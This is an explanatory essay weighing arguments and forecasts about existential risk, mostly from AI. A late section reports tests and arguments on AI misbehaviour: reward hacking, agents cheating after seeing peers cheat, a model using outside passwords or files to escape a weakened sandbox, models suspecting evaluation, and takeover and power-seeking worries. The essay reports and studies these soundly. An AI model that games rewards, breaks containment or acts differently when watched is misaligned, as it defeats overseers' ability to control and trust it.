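Ord considers a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species, a reasonable assumption for humanity's expected lifespan. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting as long as the nautilus would raise the average above that. He called the assumption that risk will stay high more contentious. Another reader asked why, and said that this was the main point of disagreement.

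### Will the people be there?

These estimates also assume that the world's population will stay near its current size. Thorstad objects that the number of people the Earth could support is a poor guide to how many will be born. Worldwide fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3. In 2022 the rate was 1.8 in the United States, 1.4 in Japan and 1.1 in South Korea. Most demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100, at no more than 11 or 12 billion, and then decline.

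Mike Geruso and Dean Spears projected what would happen if fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman. With a replacement rate of two, each generation would be about 83 percent the size of the one before, so all future generations together would be only about six times as large as the first (1 + 0.83 + 0.83² + … ≈ 6). They project 20 to 30 billion future births, whereas MacAskill had imagined 50 quadrillion. On Geruso and Spears's projection, extinction would prevent about three future lives for each person now alive.

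Groups that have large families might eventually reverse the decline. Thorstad answers that fertility is falling in those groups too and that children often don't adopt their parents' views about family size. Ord thinks extrapolating current trends for millions of years is even less reliable, and he doubts that adding a chance of permanent decline would change the expected value much. He has a point about the arithmetic, because with a 90 percent chance of decline and a 10 percent chance that the population holds steady for a million years, the expected number of future people falls only about tenfold.

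Settling space would not remove the issue. Thorstad uses a model by Tarsney in which humanity expands in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In this model, spending a million dollars on preventing extinction does more good than spending it on global health if the risk is below about 1.3 percent a century. If colonists instead spend a thousand years filling each new planet before they move on, as Thorstad supposes, the risk has to be below about 0.15 percent.

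### Catastrophes that people survive

Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99 percent of humanity could rebuild. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) asked whether economists' models of fertility support that assumption. In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. After a disaster, each survivor has more land, grows richer and has more children, until the population recovers. But economists generally think this model doesn't apply to modern families, who have had fewer children as they have become richer.

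The other models do not predict a full recovery. If social norms determine family size, survivors will have the usual number of children and the population will stay below its former path. In the Barro-Becker model, which economists often use to study fertility, a shortage of workers raises wages. Parents then give up more income when they spend time on children, so they may have fewer, and a large loss of population can grow over the generations.

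Alexandrie and Eden's best example is a war that kills half of all people and destroys half of the world's capital, such as factories and buildings. Each survivor has the same wages and wealth as before and so has no economic reason to have more children, which means the population stays 50 percent lower. If Parfit's war destroyed 99 percent of the capital along with 99 percent of the people, 99 percent of later lives would also be lost, and extinction would add little to that loss.

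They compare disasters by dividing the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. Extinction scores 100/100, or 1, and the war that eliminates half of each scores 50/50, also 1. In their version of the Barro-Becker model, disasters that kill more than about 13 percent of people score higher than extinction. A longtermist should spend money where the score is highest, provided that governments already divide their spending so that an extra dollar saves the same number of living people whichever danger it goes to.

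Few governments plan that carefully, and no fertility model can be trusted to predict populations thousands of years ahead. Alexandrie and Eden show how extreme such a model's results can be. They consider a package that saves one person with bed nets for $5,000 and adds $40,000 of capital to keep wealth per person constant. If the population stays larger forever and the future would otherwise hold 10²⁴ lives, each $100 adds 275 billion lives, about a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for biosecurity. Multiplying by 10²⁴ makes almost any permanent change look very valuable, and Alexandrie and Eden warn readers not to take their figure literally.

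Their doubt about recovery is more useful than the package because it gives even governments that think mainly about the far future a reason to care about disasters that kill a third of humanity. Governments often don't have to choose between preparing for moderate disasters and extreme ones, because the same early warning system can detect both kinds of pandemic.

### The time of perils

A high risk now is a strong reason to act if the risk will later fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the perilous period lasts *N* centuries, counting this one, and the risk afterward is *s* per century. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is then worth at most one century for the perilous period, plus:

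*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *s*)/*s*

If the peril lasts only one century, the value of the policy rises in proportion to *r*, so removing a tenth of a 20 percent risk is worth twenty times as much as removing a tenth of a 1 percent risk. If the peril lasts longer, anyone is unlikely to reach safety. The table shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk stays at 20 percent throughout the perilous period.

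| Later risk per century | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because it had become powerful without becoming wise. Ord hopes that it will mature and acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad asks how much safer these virtues would make us. If a country with 5 percent of the world's people began to care about everyone equally, it would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction. That would be a great improvement, but lowering the risk from 20 percent to 0.01 percent means dividing it by 2,000.

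Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument from economics. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a sensible society moves workers and research into safety. Under certain conditions, risk in his model rises and then falls toward zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. But risk in the model comes from consumption, while most of the risk that worries Ord comes from new technologies. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a device that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could push them toward it. And societies may spend too little on safety, because each country would rather let others pay.

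Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000. Colonies around distant stars might have years of warning before a man-made disaster reached them, but they probably won't exist for many millennia. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could hold out against a machine that had taken control of the Earth.

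Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI will end the perilous period. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, by David Bernard, divides that scenario into 18 premises. For example, AI must be able to prevent the other catastrophes, remain aligned with human values indefinitely, and never come under a bad actor's control. If every premise were necessary and independent and had a 50 percent chance of being true, the scenario would have a chance of about 1 in 260,000. At 75 percent each, the chance would be 0.56 percent, and at 90 percent it would be 15 percent. Bernard warns that the premises are correlated and that some may be unnecessary, so these figures only illustrate how quickly a scenario with many premises can become improbable.

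Lasting safety would also require later generations to cooperate. If the goal is a risk of one in a million per century, a single century at one in ten carries as much risk as 100,000 centuries that meet the goal. Ord agrees that this is a serious problem, and has suggested a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a shrinking share of a fixed budget of risk.

### How much doubt is enough?

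Most of Thorstad's critics answer that the time of perils hypothesis needs only a reasonable chance of being true. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the same forum, argues that some dangers do not recur every century. Humanity may face the arrival of superintelligent AI only once, and if people survive it, much of the danger may be over. The essay gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why not 0.5 or 50 percent, the author called the estimate a subjective judgment.

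Even a rough judgment like this makes a large difference. Suppose the risk is 20 percent this century, with a 10 percent chance that it then drops permanently to 0.01 percent and a 90 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk is sure to stay at 20 percent. Even with only a 1 percent chance of the drop, it is worth about 2 centuries. But this holds only if the uncertainty is about whether the risk will fall. If the total risk is constant but unknown, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century at every possible level, and therefore on average too.

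*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* extends the reply by assigning a 10 percent chance that near-perfect safety is possible, and a 10 percent chance that humanity would live to reach it. Together these make preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² lives. One commenter objected that this changes the argument, because people who began by fearing a dangerous technology must now also believe that it can remove nearly every other danger. Many of them, including some funders, may find that much harder to accept.

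The same difficulty affects asteroid monitoring, which some longtermists regard as their safest example because astronomers can calculate the danger. Greaves and MacAskill estimated that early monitoring cost 14 cents for each life saved. But a participant in *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David*, a forum thread about Thorstad's work, pointed out that monitoring protects a much smaller future if AI is likely to end humanity soon.

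Ord thinks a better criticism would target expected value itself, because so much of it comes from a small chance of an extremely long future. Tarsney's model supports this. According to a Global Priorities Institute summary, spending on the long term can be over a hundred billion times better than spending on present needs. That result requires only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the yearly risk is at most one in a million, and a one in a million chance that the average star will support at least 10²⁵ lives at a time. A reader wary of Pascal's mugger has little reason to trust this result. A 10 percent chance of lasting safety is different, because it makes success only ten times less likely.

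### What remains for people alive now

Shulman and Thornley's case for protecting people alive today does not depend on forecasts about distant centuries. Thorstad accepts that some measures may be worth their cost for this protection alone, and says that his arguments do little to challenge those measures.

Their $400 billion package would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, saving about 8 million people now alive in expectation. Even on Thorstad's pessimistic assumption of a constant 20 percent risk per century, including future generations, with ten billion lives in each century, raises the total to 0.001 × 10 billion / 0.2, or 50 million lives, at $8,000 each.

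That is far below the official US value of $14.2 million, but somewhat more than the $5,000 it costs to save a life with bed nets. At Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate of 0.5 points, the package costs $1,600 a life, less than the nets. It is a good purchase for a government at either figure. A donor choosing between the package and the nets needs to know how much the package would reduce the risk, and whether later centuries will be safer than this one.

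## Are the probabilities tiny, and can they be known?

Many writers on existential risk, including Shulman and Thornley, rely on the estimates Toby Ord gave in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in a million from asteroids and comets. He warned that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

A 1 in 10 chance of catastrophe from AI isn't tiny, but that figure is one philosopher's considered judgment, whereas astronomers can derive the asteroid figure largely from observation. A critic may reasonably doubt that anyone knows the AI risk to within a factor of three, or even a hundred.

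### Risks with a record and risks without one

Astronomers can estimate how often an asteroid might destroy a civilization, even though nobody has seen it happen. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) describe the method in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Observers have recorded thousands of small impacts, and the frequency of impacts falls in a regular way as their energy rises. Suppose an impact of a certain energy happens once a century, and impacts become six times rarer with each tenfold increase in energy. An impact with ten million times the energy is seven tenfold steps up, so its chance in any century is 1 in 6⁷, or about 1 in 280,000. Researchers then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out how large an impact would darken the skies with dust and ruin agriculture worldwide.

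The probability of a catastrophic pandemic is harder to estimate than that of an asteroid strike, but easier than that of a catastrophe caused by AI. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, experienced forecasters gave a 1 percent chance that a natural pathogen would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and a 0.8 percent chance that an engineered one would. Centuries of outbreaks provide fairly direct evidence about the first risk, but little about the second, which depends on whether somebody will want to make such a pathogen and be able to.

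For AI there is no record, and the baseline risk is also hard to define. People don't affect whether an asteroid heads for Earth, so the risk without countermeasures is well defined. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that without human activity there would be no AI, and that companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, which goes too far, because a government can still ask what would happen if it added nothing to what companies already do. But forecasters who assume different amounts of safety work by companies are answering different questions, even if the wording is the same.

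### The tournament of 2022

The most thorough attempt to quantify these dangers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it brought together experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The 169 participants answered 172 questions between them and spent months trying to change each other's minds, earning money if they succeeded. Because forecasters can't be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, the organizers also rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts.

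In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, one of the organizers described questions about extinction and about a catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population within five years. Across all causes, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent.

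The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1 percent or more, and another quarter gave estimates too close to zero to be visible on the organizers' graph. A high estimate from the AI experts could therefore be more than a hundred times a low estimate from the superforecasters. The superforecasters' median is still 38 times the cut-off that Buffon proposed for probabilities too small to matter.

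Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The experts and superforecasters may have differed before they started. About 42 percent of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. We cannot infer from this who was right, since people may join the movement because they already think the danger is serious.

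The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI discussed their differences. The "concerned" participants gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the "skeptical" ones gave 0.12 percent. Much of the disagreement came from differences in outlook that went well beyond AI.

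*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on a popular technology podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly over what will happen and what causes what, and seldom over present facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects people to develop countermeasures as the technology improves, while Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the finding is mildly encouraging, because evidence can eventually settle a disagreement about forecasts, unlike one about values.

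### How the shorter forecasts have fared

Of the tournament's questions that had answers within three years, 38 are now settled. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers report that participants underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent.

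Over all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Participants were too optimistic about clean hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and individual forecasters did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change. More importantly for policy, people's accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risk, so the experts' correct forecasts don't show that they were also right about extinction.

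Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. The institute now regularly surveys a panel that includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. According to Live Science, OpenAI published a solution to one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. In November, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported, a mathematician at Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

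The panel's estimates for software were too cautious as well. In a survey from April and May, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI system would complete 80% of programming tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. The experts still did not expect AI to outperform top professionals at nearly all non-physical work until about 2050.

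### The newest estimates

The panel's experts thought faster progress in AI would make a catastrophe more likely. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked them in May and June how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They answered for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median chance of catastrophe by 2030 was 0.08 percent with slow progress and 1 percent with rapid progress. By 2100, the figures were 2 percent and 10 percent. Someone who accepted both estimates for 2100 and thought the scenarios equally likely would put the risk at 6 percent.

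The usual source for AI researchers' views is a 2023 survey. In one version of the question, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers running from 0 to 70 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50 percent on a very similar question from the audience at a Harvard event on AI and extinction. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most, and the wording had also changed slightly.

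In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question the researchers had answered. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a much narrower spread than among the researchers. These results are weak evidence about the danger because the models were trained on text that includes published estimates, and 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave higher figures, but Kauk does not claim that those figures are better informed.

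| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |
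| Language models, 2026 (Kauk) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 10% |

These probabilities are for different outcomes, so comparing two of them may mean comparing the death of every human with the death of one in ten. Some "catastrophes" are smaller still. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) counts harm as catastrophic if it kills more than a million people or costs more than $100 billion. By the estimate that Shulman and Thornley used, Covid-19 cost the United States 160 times that dollar threshold. The paper surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. AI with dangerous capabilities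 scored highest, at 21.5 percent. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

For another survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analyzed replies from 4,260 researchers surveyed in the summer of 2024. They deliberately did not ask for probabilities, because they think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. When they asked what one thing worried respondents most about AI, only 3 percent named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use and 9 percent misinformation. This doesn't contradict the median of 5 percent in the 2023 survey. A researcher can believe that AI has a 1 in 20 chance of ending humanity's control of its future and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. But the replies suggest that many who give such a number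 when asked do not consider that risk their main concern.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use any of these estimates. They write that if they announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, nobody would take the claim seriously without evidence. They think people have forgotten to ask for evidence with AI, because a number looks like the result of a method even when it is a guess.

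One way to support a probability is to count similar events, called a reference class, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have tried using the extinction of other animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly industrial accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on whether anyone can build a superintelligent machine or would lose control of it. A forecaster might instead derive the probability from a theory, as is done for asteroid impacts. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

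Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the remaining option, the forecaster's track record, could never reveal whether someone overestimates rare events. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1 percent, in which case G reports 1 percent. F is obviously the better forecaster, since G would give a 1 percent chance to a one in a million event.

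Suppose we grade F and G with the logarithmic score. A forecaster who gives an event probability *q* scores ln *q* if it happens and ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better. F and G do equally well on the 99 percent of events whose true probability is above 1 percent. On the rest, G is too high by an average of half a percentage point. This gives G an average disadvantage over all forecasts on the order of one ten-thousandth of a point, whereas luck moves a single score by about a third of a point. Luck averages out slowly, so it would take around 100 million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance that F's record looked better than G's. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it would take about a trillion.

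These totals assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent. Overestimates of rare events are therefore easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, at least in fields that produce many rare events. But people who forecast AI risk have far fewer than 1,000 settled questions about rare disasters, and someone who judged floods or bankruptcies well might still be wrong about superintelligence.

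Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. This last point is only partly a criticism, because a high estimate can be the right response to uncertainty. If a forecaster thinks it equally likely that the real chance is 10 percent or 1 in 10,000, the right figure for an expected-value calculation is the average, about 5 percent, which is half the higher figure but about 500 times the lower one.

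Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument is political. They argue that a government, unlike a private investor acting on a hunch, owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, especially when the burden falls much more heavily on some than on others. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models for anyone to download and modify. The companies and researchers who would lose by this could reasonably ask why, and "a panel of forecasters said 3 percent" is a poor answer if the forecasters can't explain the 3 percent. The issue is no longer hypothetical, since the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes.

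### Doing nothing also needs a number

An early commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that it is low. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid saying so, but they do claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. They left the defense of this claim to a later essay. To support it, they would have to compare the risk with and without restrictions, which requires a judgment about the same unprecedented events. The comparison might be easier than an absolute estimate, since one can sometimes tell which of two bridges is stronger without knowing when either will fall. But they would still need an argument other than that the probabilities are unknowable.

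A government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate, even if it is unstated. Suppose a $400 billion program would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI over the next ten years and have no other benefit. If we value an American life at $14.2 million and discount as Shulman and Thornley did, the program is worth its cost when that risk is above about 0.17 percent. A government that believes the program would work but refuses to fund it because of its cost is acting as though the risk is lower than that. If we spread the tournament's estimates evenly over the century, the AI experts' median is about 0.4 percent a decade and the superforecasters' is about 0.05 percent, so refusing makes sense if we use the superforecasters' figure but not the experts'.

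Narayanan and Kapoor would give more weight to the superforecasters, because past research had found that people trained in forecasting do better than specialists. But on the tournament questions that have been settled, the two groups were about equally accurate overall and the superforecasters did worse on AI, which weakens that argument. The evidence doesn't favor averaging the two groups' medians over using either one.

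The demand for justification is harder to answer, and it is strongest against measures that take something away from particular people. Those who make it place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, so they set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. But a company that releases a dangerous system also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and those people could demand justification too. States routinely stop people from endangering their neighbors without knowing exactly how likely an accident is, though they can usually explain how it would happen and have some evidence for each part of the explanation.

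There is much less disagreement about spending on research, monitoring and protection. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked that such policies also do some good if the risk is high, which seems a fair addition. Early warning of new pathogens would help in both cases, while a law that only required companies to publish their safety plans might help if the risk is negligible but not if it is high.

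### What bears on the risk from AI now

In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known argument for the danger from AI as a series of steps. The first is that by 2070 it will be possible to build very capable AI systems that plan and act for themselves, and there will be strong incentives to do so. The next is that systems whose goals suit us will be much harder to build than systems that only look attractive to deploy. The remaining steps are that some systems with unsuitable goals will seek power over people, that they will end up disempowering humanity completely, and that this will be an existential catastrophe.

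The abilities of AI systems in late 2026 make the first two steps toward extinction much easier to believe than they were in 2021, but they don't settle the later steps. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues, evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole path. A system's ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis, for example, does not show that it wants to control people or has any means of doing so. The paper gives no probability of extinction.

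Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the steps about goals and power. Many writers rely on the idea that almost any intelligent agent will seek power because it is useful for almost any goal. Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that much follows from this. Money would help him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the far stronger claim that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the mathematical theorems establish this.

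Thorstad does not deny that AI systems pick up goals that nobody intended. A system rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. But he replies that these were simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people want. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

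The refusal shows that the model could identify the right answer, but not that it would act on it when a task rewarded something else. Recent tests give some reason to doubt that it would. In November 2026, Sumer Vaid reported on 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after they saw a teammate's cheating accepted. The same month, Help Net Security reported on a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain a model. Claude Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios.

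None of these agents tried to take over the world, so the experiments don't answer Thorstad's main objection. But they weaken his claim that models that understand human wishes won't exploit badly specified goals. Training can reduce this behavior, since the later Mythos 5.2 broke out of the sandbox's limits in only 3.1 percent of scenarios. It is unclear how far to trust that improvement. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an evaluation, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Thorstad's critique also omits dangers that don't require a power-seeking AI, such as a terrorist using AI to design a virus.

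Some people who know the technology well have become much more alarmed. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, had long expected progress to be gradual enough for people to make it safe. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, and that most people could die. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, Forbes Australia reported, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. The cheating that Vaid observed is consistent with this.

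Christiano's warning deserves more attention than an anonymous survey answer because he gave a mechanism that others can test and has become less optimistic about timing. It is still one person's judgment, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists estimates by prominent individuals from under 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent, including an earlier 46 percent from Christiano. A takeover is not the same as extinction or mass death, so his statement does not directly contradict the expert panel's estimate of a 1 percent chance, even with rapid progress, that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2030.

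A "high" probability could mean many things. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Christiano's forecast has a date close enough to check, unlike most forecasts of existential risk. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2029, that will be strong evidence against a forecast of 90 percent but very weak evidence against one of 15 percent.

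## Does talk of existential risk draw attention from present harms?

Warnings like Christiano's make headlines, and some critics think the headlines do harm. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. The next month the journal *Nature* ran an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics who agree usually point to biased software, misinformation, surveillance and lost jobs. They fear that ministers worried about extinction will neglect problems such as flawed hiring software.

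### What the critics claim

*Nature*'s editors compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the editorial as arguing that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race to build AI, which helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. The editorial also argued that such talk lets a small group of executives and engineers dominate the debate.

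A more careful version comes from Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine Noema. They accept that a rogue superintelligence could conceivably kill everyone, and they want some research on the danger to continue. They object to the words "global priority". A government can pass only so many laws in a year, academics can study only so many problems, and money for one cause is not available for another. (Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and Nick Clegg made a similar complaint when he was president of global affairs at Meta, so talk of doom can hardly be the whole industry's chosen strategy.)

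Richards and colleagues compare AI with asteroids, on which the world spends little because a large strike is improbable. That comparison depends on the probabilities, and even the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI, which is low for this debate, is 3,800 times Ord's estimate for asteroids and comets.

They also claim that prioritizing existential risk may make known harms harder to deal with, but that "the converse is not true". Limited attention alone can't justify this claim, because an hour spent on biased software is also an hour not spent on preventing extinction. Their reason is that work on present problems often helps with future ones. For example, teaching people to resist manipulation by today's chatbots might help them resist a cleverer system later. That is plausible for manipulation and autonomous weapons, but much less so for hiring software, which has little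 to do with engineered viruses.

The charge of distraction covers at least four claims: that the public worries less about present harms, that newspapers print fewer stories about them, that funders give less money to people who study them, and that lawmakers spend less time on them. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. Each involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. If spending on present harms has doubled but would have tripled without the talk of extinction, the critics are right about funding even though spending rose.

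### When is a disaster unlikely enough to ignore?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks *Nature*'s editors overlooked a basic rule of safety. As he puts it in *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024), the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending one heart attack victim home is much worse than wasting a test.

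His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather might make the seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their recommendation to wait. Thiokol's managers then overruled the engineers, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

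For AI, Price suggests the safety of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit. Airlines have about one serious accident in 10 million flights. By his own rule the limit should be far lower, since an air crash does not kill eight billion people. NASA's target for a crew of seven allowed 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. Keeping expected deaths that low with everyone alive at stake would require:

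0.00007 / 8 billion ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹⁵

This is within a factor of ten of the limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year that Kent derived from radiation standards. No one could demonstrate that a new technology is that safe, so the rule needs some protection against Pascal's mugger. For this, Price relies on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and adds that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny.

Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, had already applied the argument to *Nature* itself. They argue that because the journal has great influence on science policy, its editors should have weighed the cost of being wrong before dismissing the concern as "fearmongering narratives". They doubt that the editors had the expertise to rule the danger out, and they find it absurd to suppose that people can't worry about two things at once. Both men have held senior posts at Cambridge's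 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so they are not neutral about the value of the subject. *Nature* printed a letter from them in October 2023.

Their argument is a good answer to "stop talking", because anyone who gives that advice needs to be very confident that the risk is negligible. It is a weaker answer to Richards and colleagues, who don't want the talk to stop. We can use Price's rule to judge when a danger is too serious to ignore, but not to decide whether it should get 1 percent of a regulator's time or 50. A hospital can test everyone with chest pain because the test uses few resources, but if the tests filled every bed, other patients would suffer. The critics think something like this is happening to people whom AI harms now, which is an empirical claim.

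### Do alarming headlines crowd out other worries?

The best evidence concerns the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The participants were American in the first and third experiments, and half American and half British in the second. Some read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how much those outcomes would matter if they happened.

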